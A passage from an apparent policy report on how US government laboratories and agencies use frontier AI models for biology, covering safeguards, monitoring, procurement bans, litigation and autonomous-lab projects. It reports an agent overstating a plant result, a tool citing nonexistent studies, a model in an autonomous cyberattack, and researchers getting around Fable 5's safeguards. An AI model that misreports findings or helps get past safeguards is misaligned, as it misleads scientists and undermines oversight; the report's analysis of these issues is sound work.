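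OpenAI has not said whether Venado runs the public version of o3 or one that refuses less, a difference that matters a great deal to biologists. It said publicly that the Pentagon would not get models with their "guardrails off", but it has not said the same about Los Alamos. The laboratory's staff may also be able to retrain the model to answer more questions. They could have a good reason to, but the safe use of a model with fewer refusals and no real-time blocking would depend entirely on its users. Encryption could stop the staff from altering or copying the weights, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether it used any, or what the licence permits.

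Upgrading the model would make these questions more pressing. OpenAI delivered o3 two months before it first treated a model as High capability in biology. Before installing a model with that rating, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI would have to determine that the safeguards against misuse were sufficient on a machine it cannot monitor. Theft of the model is probably a smaller concern at a nuclear weapons laboratory.

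### Review by OpenAI researchers with security clearances

OpenAI has described one safeguard that can work without a connection to Venado. In January 2025 it promised that its researchers with security clearances would help with "careful and selective review of use cases and consultations on AI safety". A use case is a proposed application of the model, such as choosing drug candidates for a particular disease.

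The promise is vague. OpenAI made it in a paragraph about nuclear security, so it may not cover biology. "Selective" could mean that OpenAI supports only some uses or examines only some. It is also unclear whether the researchers with clearances do the reviewing or only advise on safety. OpenAI has not said how many of them there are, when they become involved or whether they can stop a project. Neither Los Alamos nor the NNSA mentioned the arrangement when they announced that the model was running.

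Suppose it does cover biology, and a team at Livermore wants o3 to help choose among antibodies against a dangerous virus. A reviewer could ask whether the team also wants the model to predict which mutations would let the virus escape those antibodies. These predictions would help a vaccine designer, but they would also help someone who wanted to defeat the vaccine. The reviewer might suggest leaving that step out or restricting who sees the results. Someone who knows how o3 tends to fail could also tell the team which answers to check by other means. This advice would be useful because OpenAI's staff know the model better than the laboratory's many virus experts do.

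The reviewer would have much more trouble finding out what the team did afterwards. If one member began asking which mutations would help the virus spread, the approved proposal would not show it. A proposal can also leave out its most sensitive part, and some uses may never reach a reviewer. Finding these cases requires the logs, which the laboratory presumably holds. A reviewer who sees only what the laboratory chooses to provide can judge whether a plan is sensible, but not whether it is complete or whether anyone is following it.

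A security clearance does not solve this problem. It makes someone eligible to see secrets, but the government still decides which secrets that person needs to know for the job, and it can withdraw the clearance. A reviewer would also have difficulty reporting a concern, because they could not describe a classified project to colleagues without clearances. Those colleagues may include members of the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards for OpenAI's models. The company might then not know what its own researcher had found when it decides whether to supply the next version.

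OpenAI could make the review much stronger by obtaining the right to have its own staff draw a random sample of prompts. It could also install a classifier whose records the project teams cannot edit, and let the researchers with clearances read those records on site. Its agreement with the Pentagon already pairs such researchers with safeguards that the company runs, so the researchers there should have some evidence of their own. For Los Alamos, OpenAI has mentioned only the researchers, not the safeguards. Unless those researchers can also read the logs, only the laboratories' own managers and security officers can check how scientists use the model.

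## 2025 and 2026: government editions of commercial models, and orders that cut off access

Few government biologists can use Venado. Those who have a frontier model at work usually have a business chatbot bought by their employer, sometimes in a government edition. These editions protect an agency's data better than a public account does, but nothing suggests that they answer more biology questions. Agencies can also lose access quickly. In February 2026, President Trump ordered them to stop using Anthropic's models, and in June a separate order led the company to withdraw its two newest models from every customer.

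### What the government editions change

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov on 28 January 2025, two days before it announced its agreement on Venado. An agency installs the product in its own section of Microsoft's commercial or government cloud. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), this helps the agency follow its own security and privacy rules, which may cover criminal records, arms exports or sensitive military information. OpenAI also expected this setup to speed up agencies' approval of its tools for non-public data. Staff would get GPT-4o, then the company's main model, and many of the features of its business product, ChatGPT Enterprise.

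OpenAI applied its ordinary usage policies to ChatGPT Gov and announced no change in what the model would refuse. It reported that more than 90,000 users in federal, state and local government had sent over 18 million messages since 2024, or about 200 each. Most of the government work it described was clerical, and its examples included translation, basic coding and routine paperwork. The only scientific example was Los Alamos, where staff used ChatGPT Enterprise for research.

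In early 2025 OpenAI was still seeking FedRAMP authorisation for ChatGPT Enterprise, which it hosts itself. By August 2026 it had obtained the authorisation, and agencies could use the GPT-5.6 models through that product (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). Weeks earlier, one of OpenAI's advanced models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack. FedRAMP reviewers assess how a cloud service protects information, for example through encryption and login controls, but not what a model tells a biologist.

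Hosting affects who can spot misuse. OpenAI runs ChatGPT Enterprise and can monitor it. With ChatGPT Gov, conversations stay in the agency's workspace and Microsoft runs the underlying service, so OpenAI probably sees much less. A model's trained refusals are the same in both products and have the same weaknesses, such as the gaps SecureBio found in GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic changed more in its own national security edition, Claude Gov, which it introduced in June 2025 for US agencies that work with classified information. A person familiar with the product said it could run in top-secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are better at languages and intelligence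 documents that matter to these agencies. Anthropic said the models had gone through the same safety testing as its other models, and its announcement did not mention biology.

Fewer refusals over classified material could still help a biodefence analyst. An ordinary model might decline to summarise a secret report on another country's weapons programme because of its classification marking, and Claude Gov should not. If the analyst then asked how to fix a production step described in the report, that would be a request for weapons help, and nothing Anthropic has published suggests that Claude Gov would give it.

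Anthropic can also relax its usage policy by contract. The policy governs what customers may do with a model, which is separate from what the model will refuse to do. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company, for example, to let carefully selected government bodies analyse foreign intelligence. Anthropic considers a body's legal powers, how independent its oversight is, and whether it is willing to keep discussing its uses with the company. The ban on designing or using weapons still applies to everyone.

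As of March 2026, these exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), the lower of the two protection levels Anthropic had used for its recent models. They did not cover the models with the strictest biology safeguards, such as Claude Opus 4, one of the models in Active Site's trial. Anthropic had launched that model at ASL-3 in May 2025, with real-time blocking aimed mainly at biological and similar weapons. In autumn 2026, Anthropic relaxed biology limits for vetted institutions through a separate programme for its Mythos 5.1 model.

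Google's counterpart is Gemini for Government, which the company hosts in its own authorised cloud. It is unclear whether this edition refuses the same biology requests as the public Gemini.

| Product | Where it runs | Known changes to refusals or terms of use | Known changes to biology limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Gov | The agency's section of Microsoft's commercial or government cloud | None | None |
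| ChatGPT Enterprise with FedRAMP authorisation | OpenAI's managed service | None | None |
| Claude Gov | Classified government networks | Fewer refusals over classified information; a contract may allow foreign intelligence analysis | None |
| Gemini for Government | Google's cloud | None | None |

The table may omit terms that an agency negotiated privately. Data security is separate from looser limits on biology. A public-health laboratory that wants to analyse virus sequences linked to patient records needs somewhere secure to store them, which any of these products might provide. If its scientists then ask which mutations could help the virus spread, they may get the same refusal as a member of the public. They would need trusted access to get past the refusal, but that alone would not secure the patient records.

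### Claude at Lawrence Livermore

The largest known purchase by a laboratory with a biodefence programme was of an ordinary business product, Claude for Enterprise. In July 2025, after a pilot, Anthropic made it available to all of Lawrence Livermore, about 10,000 people. About 3,200 of them had already tried Claude at an event in March, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*. The 10,000 figure counts everyone with access, and far fewer may have used it.

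Anthropic listed two uses that involve biology. Computational biologists would process large sets of simulation data for biosecurity research and to detect biological threats faster. After a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological incident, emergency teams would analyse data from the National Atmospheric Release Advisory Center, which predicts how hazardous material spreads through the air. Both tasks are mostly data handling and coding, which a public model would rarely refuse to do, so the standard safeguards may have caused Livermore's biologists little trouble. Anthropic gave no results for either use.

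The licence included security features that large employers expect, such as encryption, activity logs and control over which staff can use which functions. The logs could help Livermore's managers notice misuse. Anthropic also wrote of teams "potentially spanning classified and unclassified projects", but a laboratory could not normally put classified data into a commercial cloud product. Neither party has announced different biology limits for Livermore. Its staff presumably met the same refusals and real-time blocking as other business customers, unless the laboratory obtained an unannounced exemption.

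Other DOE laboratories used Claude. Lawrence Berkeley had access, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), and Idaho National Laboratory was trying it for coding and other tasks, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*.

Public inventories of AI use reveal little about biology at the laboratories. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reviewed 20 agencies' inventories for 2025 and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. But the inventories omit most research and development and all national security uses, so much of the biology would be missing. Agencies can also buy Claude through Amazon, Google or the software company Palantir, and the entry may then name only the reseller.

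### Chatbots at the health agencies

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave Claude to all its staff in December 2025. HHS includes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so the rollout should have reached biologists who track outbreaks as well as those who fund or review research. Anthropic charged each agency one dollar for the year under a discount scheme run by the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing office. HHS staff also had ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini.

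The best-known health deployment is Elsa, an assistant that the FDA launched in the summer of 2025 to speed up reviews of new products. The agency originally built it on Claude, according to a Stat report cited in Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*. The FDA introduced it for tasks such as summarising reports of side effects, comparing drug labels and writing code. In July 2025 CNN reported that FDA employees had seen Elsa cite studies that did not exist.

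An invented study is a serious error in a drug review, but it has little to do with the refusal boundary. Elsa's users mostly ask about documents companies have submitted, and a wrong summary could mislead a reviewer even if every question is harmless. Someone has to check the answers, as with the faulty DNA sequences in Active Site's trial, and checking takes up some of the time the tool was supposed to save. Much less is public about what CDC and NIH scientists did with Claude, so the department-wide rollout is evidence of access but not much evidence of benefit.

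### The order of February 2026

These biologists lost access because of a dispute over weapons and surveillance. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, without these restrictions, and gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree.

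Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but argued that a few uses could undermine democratic values or went beyond what the technology could do safely. The government objected to a supplier deciding which uses to allow. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic's AI*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department should not have to call Amodei for permission to shoot down enemy drones. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026), citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the two had also argued over whether Claude could help to shoot down a nuclear missile.

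About an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency on social media to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use" of Anthropic's technology, but he also allowed six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump directs U.S. agencies to toss Anthropic’s AI*. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that companies doing business with the military could not do any with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

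Almost at once, HHS's deputy chief AI officer, Arman Sharma, told staff by email that the department was disabling Claude and would keep their conversation histories. The following Monday his office described the step as temporary and said it was waiting for more detailed guidance. It asked the technology chiefs of each division to find out which systems depended on Anthropic and what could replace them, but not to change anything yet. The FDA's technology office told its users to move their work to another approved tool.

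The ban was manageable for everyday writing and coding. About 100 engineers at the Treasury switched to other companies' models without trouble, a spokesman told FedScoop. The State Department had built its internal chatbot on several models, so it could simply remove Claude. A specialised biology tool may be harder to move, because models differ in what they refuse and in the mistakes they make. If the FDA still ran Elsa on Claude, it would have had to test a replacement on real review documents before relying on it. HHS did not immediately tell Fierce Biotech how the ban would affect the FDA.

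The effect at DOE is less clear. In early March an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. These included a tool that Anthropic and the NNSA had developed to detect attempts to misuse AI for nuclear weapons. DOE did not answer FedScoop's questions about phasing Claude out. It is not known whether Livermore switched Claude off, or for how long. If it did, up to 10,000 people lost access because of the ban, which was over contract terms unrelated to their work.

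### The litigation

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had issued its designations under two different laws. In California, it challenged one of those designations and Trump's government-wide ban. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked both in March, finding that the government's actions appeared "designed to punish Anthropic", according to FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation*. By then, the company knew of six agencies that had ended contracts or stopped using its products. Ten more still had contracts or used its technology through other suppliers.

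HHS staff regained access to Claude and their earlier conversations, according to TechRadar's *Judge blocks Trump crackdown on Anthropic, restoring Claude access*. They had been without it for weeks. The court order allowed agencies to use Claude again, but they could still doubt that it would stay available, and an agency that had already moved its work elsewhere might see no reason to return.

On 27 August, the day Trump's six-month phase-out would have ended, Lin ruled for Anthropic. The law in the California case defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she found that a company enforcing its contract in good faith did not meet that definition. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, and she barred the government from enforcing the measures against the company, according to CBS News' *Judge rules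 Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's second designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive, like the words around it, and that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

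The ruling could affect biology safeguards too. A developer that trains its model to refuse questions about making a virus more dangerous has also restricted what its product will do. A military biodefence programme might argue that its contract entitled it to answers. No court has decided such a case, and the Pentagon would still have to find that the refusal created a national security risk. But under the majority's reading, a developer could not defend the safeguard by showing a good reason for it.

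National Law Review warns that ordinary commercial features could count as well, such as the ability to update a product or cut off a customer who has not paid. OpenAI cites similar controls as advantages of hosting its own models. After this ruling, the Pentagon may see a developer that keeps such controls as a riskier supplier.

Giving up those controls may not solve the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. This concession supports Anthropic's statement to the court that it had no kill switch. The majority still upheld the designation because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited government tasks that Claude had reportedly refused, though Anthropic had since fixed those problems.

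The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. It does not bar Anthropic from the whole government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out, and HHS is outside the ban. Livermore belongs to DOE but also does research for military sponsors, so a Livermore biologist might be allowed to use Claude on a DOE genomics project but not on a Pentagon vaccine project. Contractors with shared staff and computer systems may struggle to tell where the ban ends, and some may find it simpler to drop Claude altogether.

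Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

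### The order of June 2026

While both cases were pending, another part of the government, the Commerce Department, restricted Anthropic for a different reason. On 12 June it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the company's most powerful model, Mythos 5, which had both been released only days before. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the government imposed the restriction as an export control and cited national security. Anthropic said the order forced it to suspend access to both models for everyone at once, including Americans.

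The concern was cybersecurity. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon, its main cloud supplier, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software flaws and potentially exploit them. Officials were already worried because Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that its Mythos model was good at finding flaws that criminals could use. Nothing in AP's account suggests that biology played a part, but any biologist using Fable 5 to analyse genomes would also have lost access, since the company withdrew the whole model.

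After about two weeks, the government eased the limits on Mythos 5 for some companies and government bodies, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Anthropic made Fable 5 widely available again, but Mythos 5 returned only for organisations in the United States that the federal government had approved.

The order probably had little effect on laboratories. The models had been out for only a few days, so hardly anyone could have built a research project around them, and Anthropic's older models were not covered. A similar order a year after launch could do much more damage. A team that had tested one model on its own protocols would have to switch to an older version or a competitor's model and repeat at least some of the testing.

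Switching suppliers might not have helped for long. On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would temporarily limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to a select group of government-approved customers. Trump had also signed an executive order on vetting such models before release. An agency's access to the newest model now depended on the government's view of the model as well as the supplier's terms.

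### A nationality bar in a laboratory with foreign staff

Research laboratories would find it hard to work under a rule like the 12 June order. Many scientists at DOE's open-research laboratories are foreign citizens, and they often work in teams of mixed nationality. US export rules generally treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, though they exempt permanent residents. If the June order worked the same way, it would have barred a Canadian biologist on a temporary visa at Lawrence Berkeley from using Mythos 5, but not a Canadian colleague with a green card.

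A laboratory can apply such a rule more easily than the developer can. DOE laboratories check the citizenship of foreign staff and visitors, and Livermore's licence already let it give different employees different levels of access. Anthropic sells to the general public and does not know the nationality of most of its users, which may be why it shut the models down completely. If it had kept a separate service for institutions that could confirm their staff's nationality, American biologists at the laboratories might have kept their access.

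Blocking accounts would be easier than working out whether the restriction covers the model's answers or only its use. An American who has used the model to design antibodies, for example, will want to show them to the whole team. The laboratory would also have to deal with software that automatically sends every new DNA sequence to the model on behalf of a group that includes foreign scientists. A cautious laboratory might end the entire group's access to the model.

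The NNSA laboratories would have less difficulty in their classified work, because a security clearance normally requires US citizenship. Their unclassified biology research is more exposed, as are joint projects with allied countries, whose scientists would be foreign nationals wherever they worked.

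## November 2025 to 2026: the Genesis Mission and biology across the DOE laboratories

While Anthropic and the government were in court, DOE was building a shared platform that gives researchers access to AI models, data and supercomputers in one place. President Trump had ordered it in November 2025 as part of the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up research with AI, whose priorities include biotechnology. By autumn 2026 one plant laboratory had used the platform throughout an experiment, but much of the Mission's other biology was still being planned.

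### The order of November 2025

Trump signed the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), on 24 November. It makes the energy secretary responsible for an "American Science and Security Platform" that joins the laboratories' supercomputers to secure cloud computing, federal scientific data and AI models. The platform is also meant to include foundation models for particular sciences (large models that researchers can adapt to narrower jobs), AI agents (programs that use a model to choose and carry out a series of steps) and equipment for AI-directed experiments.

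Biotechnology is one of the order's six priority domains. The order gave the secretary 60 days to propose at least 20 national challenges. DOE announced 26 in February 2026, in areas that included biotechnology and AI-driven autonomous laboratories, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils 26 S&T AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission* (2026). By July there were 33, including one on scaling up biological discovery through data and autonomous experiments, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The order also gave DOE 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge.

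The order's security provisions mostly protect information. The platform has to meet federal standards for classification, supply chains and cybersecurity. Collaborators from outside government must comply with privacy and export-control rules before they can use its data, models or computers. The secretary must set up procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of users, but the order leaves the secretary to define those standards.

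This vetting establishes who a user is but does not cover what the user asks a model to do. The order contains nothing on biosafety, pathogens or dual-use research, and does not require anyone to review experiments that an agent proposes. Existing biosafety rules still apply to laboratory work. The secretary must report to the president every year on the platform's status, users, results and partnerships, but need not cover accidents or misuse. LawAI, a legal research organisation, saw the order as a timely chance to modernise oversight of dual-use research, and cited biotechnology as a field where dual-use problems routinely arise.

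### What the AI companies agreed to

On 18 December 2025, DOE announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Such memorandums normally record what the parties hope to do without obliging them to do it. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) describes the signatories as "interested in collaborating". Some already had projects with the laboratories, and others had only responded to a public request for information.

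OpenAI agreed to share information with DOE and to discuss further agreements as projects took shape. It gave fusion energy as an example of a possible subject. The only biology work it mentioned was its earlier evaluation work with Los Alamos, and it offered no new installation like the one on Venado.

Anthropic said more about biology and made it one of three areas of work. It suggested that Claude could support early-warning systems for pandemics, help detect biological threats and speed up drug development. It also sought to give DOE researchers a team of its engineers, who could build agents and connect Claude to scientific instruments. Anthropic's offer was the closest to biodefence, but the company presented it as an intention, writing of "potential future arrangements". Trump banned its products ten weeks later, and it is unclear whether any of the biology work had started by then.

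Google made the most specific offer. In December its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, promised scientists at all 17 national laboratories early access to its research tools, starting with AI co-scientist, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory. In July 2026 the company added $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units developers use to meter model use. Google also promised tens of thousands of laboratory staff a year of Gemini for Government, according to *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery* (Kohli and Narain, 2026). Because Google named an amount and a period, outsiders could tell if it failed to deliver.

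Researchers with Genesis awards also get two of Google's biology models. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures and interactions of proteins and other biological molecules, and AlphaGenome helps show how differences in DNA affect biology and disease. Neither is a frontier model. They return predictions about molecules rather than converse, so a chatbot's refusal training does not carry over to them. Google's examples of laboratories already benefiting came from outside biology. At the National Laboratory of the Rockies, for instance, Gemini helped cut the time needed to calibrate a microscope for materials research from over 90 minutes to about 13.

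None of the three companies said in these announcements which requests from a laboratory biologist its models would refuse, or who would watch for misuse. Without a separate arrangement, such as the one that brought GPT-Rosalind to Livermore, the biologist would probably face the same limits as any other government customer.

Members of the Mission's consortium had reported commitments of more than $800 million by July, including computing credits, access to models and direct funding, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026). By November the figure was $2.5 billion. No public breakdown shows how much of this support will reach biologists.

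### OPAL: robots, biology models and agents

The Mission's most developed biology project is the Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories (OPAL), which Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Argonne and Pacific Northwest run together. They aim to build a loop in which robots run biological experiments, models learn from the results, and agents use the models to plan the next experiments. OPAL works on crops, industrial microbes and mineral recovery, so AI models should refuse its scientists' requests much less often than those of biodefence researchers.

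The parts of the loop are at very different stages.

| Part of OPAL | What does the work | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microbe experiments at Pacific Northwest | Robots | Running since January |
| Plant measurements at Oak Ridge | Cameras and the laboratory's own vision model | Used in a 40-day experiment |
| Questions and analysis at Oak Ridge | An agent using general language models that the laboratory has not named | Used in the same experiment |
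| Prediction of what microbial genes do, at Berkeley | Biology foundation models that OPAL is building | In development |
| Protein design at Argonne | OPAL's own models and agents, with humanoid robots | Prototypes |

The robots at Pacific Northwest belong to the Anaerobic Microbial Phenotyping Platform (AMP2), which the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks built. They prepare samples of microbes that live without oxygen, move them between stations and time their incubation. In its first two months, AMP2 identified biological pathways that could help microbes recover critical minerals, according to PNNL's *Decoding the Language of Plants and Microbes Using AI* (2026), though the laboratory gave no figures. It described the robots as only a start, and considers a system autonomous when agents run continuous cycles of experiments "without human intervention". DOE plans a larger microbe facility,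 for which AMP2 is the prototype (SCI's *Autonomous labs and AI to boost biotech research* (2025)).

The models that would learn from such data are less advanced. Berkeley Lab's *Foundational AI Models to Accelerate Biological Discovery* (2026) describes them as a project that is just beginning, with control of agents to come "eventually". Biologists have far less suitable training data than chatbot developers, and laboratories organise their data in different ways. OPAL therefore needs its robots partly to produce data in a consistent form. A team at Pacific Northwest is building agents that translate raw instrument readings into terms other agents can use.

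Argonne National Laboratory wants AI agents to design proteins, write the laboratory plans and interpret the results, while robots clone the genes and make and purify the proteins. Argonne's *Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories* (OPAL) describes most of this in the future tense. If it works, dual-use questions will matter more here than elsewhere in OPAL, because the same steps could produce a useful enzyme or a harmful protein.

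### The loop at Oak Ridge, step by step

Oak Ridge has published the fullest account of a working part of OPAL. *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 360 plants of pennycress, a crop that can draw nickel out of the soil. The team gave the plants different amounts of nickel and followed them for 40 days in spring 2026.

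A conveyor carries trays of plants past cameras day and night. Every hour the new images go to Frontier, Oak Ridge's supercomputer, where a vision model marks which parts of each picture are plant. The laboratory adapted and trained this model itself. Other software then calculates traits such as height and leaf area and saves the results to a shared data store. This half of the system uses no language model, so it does not depend on chatbot suppliers.

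Biologists query the other half by typing questions to Co-Scientist, Oak Ridge's own agent, not Google's similarly named product. The agent turns a question into code, runs it on the stored data and returns the answer with the code so that the biologist can check it. If the code fails, a language model receives the error message and tries to fix the code.

When a question needs images that the vision model has not yet processed, the agent asks the biologist what they want, draws up a plan and waits for confirmation before it uses the supercomputer. The published design requires a person's approval only at this step. The biologist approves an analysis rather than an experiment, because no agent at Oak Ridge waters, doses or moves plants on its own initiative.

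Approval will matter more where agents control robots. In February, PNNL (2026) described the goal as a platform that can "tell us which experiments to do next", which leaves the decision with scientists. By April, the laboratory was describing cycles without human intervention. In August, PNNL (2026) promised that ARCADIA, its software for autonomous laboratories, would have checkpoints where scientists confirm that an agent's actions or conclusions are sound before work proceeds. Scientists could perhaps approve a whole batch of cycles in advance, but it is unclear where the checkpoints would fall in AMP2's work.

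Co-Scientist reaches its language models through the Genesis platform's Model Access Gateway, a single connection for all language-model requests. Rosendo and colleagues do not name the models. They could be commercial frontier models, which DOE promised to Genesis researchers, or free ones that the laboratories run themselves. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a language model can be useful in a plant laboratory, but the result cannot be credited to any particular developer.

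The gateway also addresses two problems that earlier deployments left open: staff can change the model behind it without rewriting the agent, and the platform can record every prompt and answer in one place. The first would have helped an agency that lost Claude overnight. Oak Ridge keeps these records with the code and data behind each result so that scientists can trace how they got it, and found that this added less than 1% to running time. A biosecurity reviewer could use the same records to look for misuse, if one were assigned to do so.

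### What the plant experiment measured

Before the agent, a scientist would have spent about 12 hours analysing an experiment of this size, and would have had the results only after the experiment ended. The agent answers a question about stored data in 3 to 10 seconds. Processing new images for eight plants takes about five minutes, or up to two hours when Frontier is busy. Rosendo and colleagues estimate that analysis is about 600 times faster with the agent and covers roughly 100 times as many traits.

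The 600-fold figure means cutting those 12 hours to 72 seconds, so it almost certainly excludes the time a scientist spends thinking of questions and checking answers. The participating biologists expect to at least double their productivity on work delayed by analysis. This is a forecast, but it is a more believable estimate of their gains.

Faster answers also let scientists fix problems during the experiment. In an exchange that Oak Ridge published as typical of real sessions, a biologist asked on 3 May for plants whose leaf area had dropped by more than 30% that day. The agent found five and suggested that the watering had failed. Technicians watered them, and four had recovered by the next morning. Under the old method, the scientists would have learned of the problem weeks too late.

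Rosendo and colleagues measured speed but did not report how often the agent was right, and another of their examples raises some doubt about its accuracy. Asked for the five plants with the largest leaves, the agent described the top plant, which had grown in nickel-treated soil, as "well above the control plants", meaning those given no nickel. Two control plants were also in the top five, and the top plant's leaf area was less than 3% larger than theirs. The agent then recommended that plant's genetic line as a candidate for breeding. A biologist who read only the interpretation, and not the table, might miss the mistake. The system can check a report against the record of what the software did, but the same model may do the checking and can miss its own errors.

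### The awards of 2026 and biology's share

DOE started paying for the platform in December 2025, as part of more than $320 million in AI awards (insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025)). In the next large round, on 22 July 2026, the department selected 278 projects, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. The teams are to get access to the platform, including models from industry partners.

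The share of Genesis Mission selections that concerns biology is not public. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists nuclear energy, mineral extraction, chip design and fusion as examples, and the largest project, in nuclear energy, is worth $60 million. Los Alamos and Sandia together lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*). The July selections were not final awards, because DOE still had to negotiate with each team and could withdraw an offer for any reason.

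ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) reports that DOE made a later, smaller round of awards in October, giving $159 million to 12 projects in the Mission's second phase, two of them in biology. The University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models for work on crops and microbes. The University of Washington will develop tools to predict and design enzymes. Both projects are building specialised biology tools, and neither had results to report yet.

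More medical research may come from other agencies. In July the White House announced over $5 billion in federal commitments to the Mission and four health challenges, on chronic disease, childhood cancer, drug discovery and veterans' health (EIN Presswire's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026)). None of the four is about outbreaks or biodefence. Several depend on patient records, and for those the order's privacy and data-access rules will matter more than any model's refusals.

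The platform is partly in service. DOE launched its main component, the American Science Cloud, in the summer of 2026 and gave 342 organisations access through the first round of funding, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). But the shared data store that OPAL uses was not yet ready for other projects, and Oak Ridge's record-keeping software was still being made into a standard service. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the Mission, said in November that a "huge amount of effort" was still needed to prepare older datasets for AI.

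Gil also wanted more funding. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would provide at most $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. In late November, Congress had not passed a budget for the Mission, and the laboratories were working under a temporary funding law due to expire on 11 December.

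## April to November 2026: GPT-Rosalind and its route for government users

The Genesis Mission gives DOE researchers access to AI models, but none of the suppliers announced a change in what those models refuse. OpenAI separately offers GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model that answers many biology questions that public ChatGPT declines. OpenAI supplies it only to organisations it has approved, and relies mainly on this vetting to prevent misuse. Since May 2026, OpenAI has accepted applications from government bodies that work on public health and biodefence.

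### From drug discovery to biodefence

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 and named it after Rosalind Franklin, the chemist whose work helped uncover the structure of DNA. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that at first only approved business customers in the United States could use it, as a free research preview. The drug makers Amgen and Moderna were among them. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI* reports that the company was also exploring protein and catalyst design with Los Alamos.

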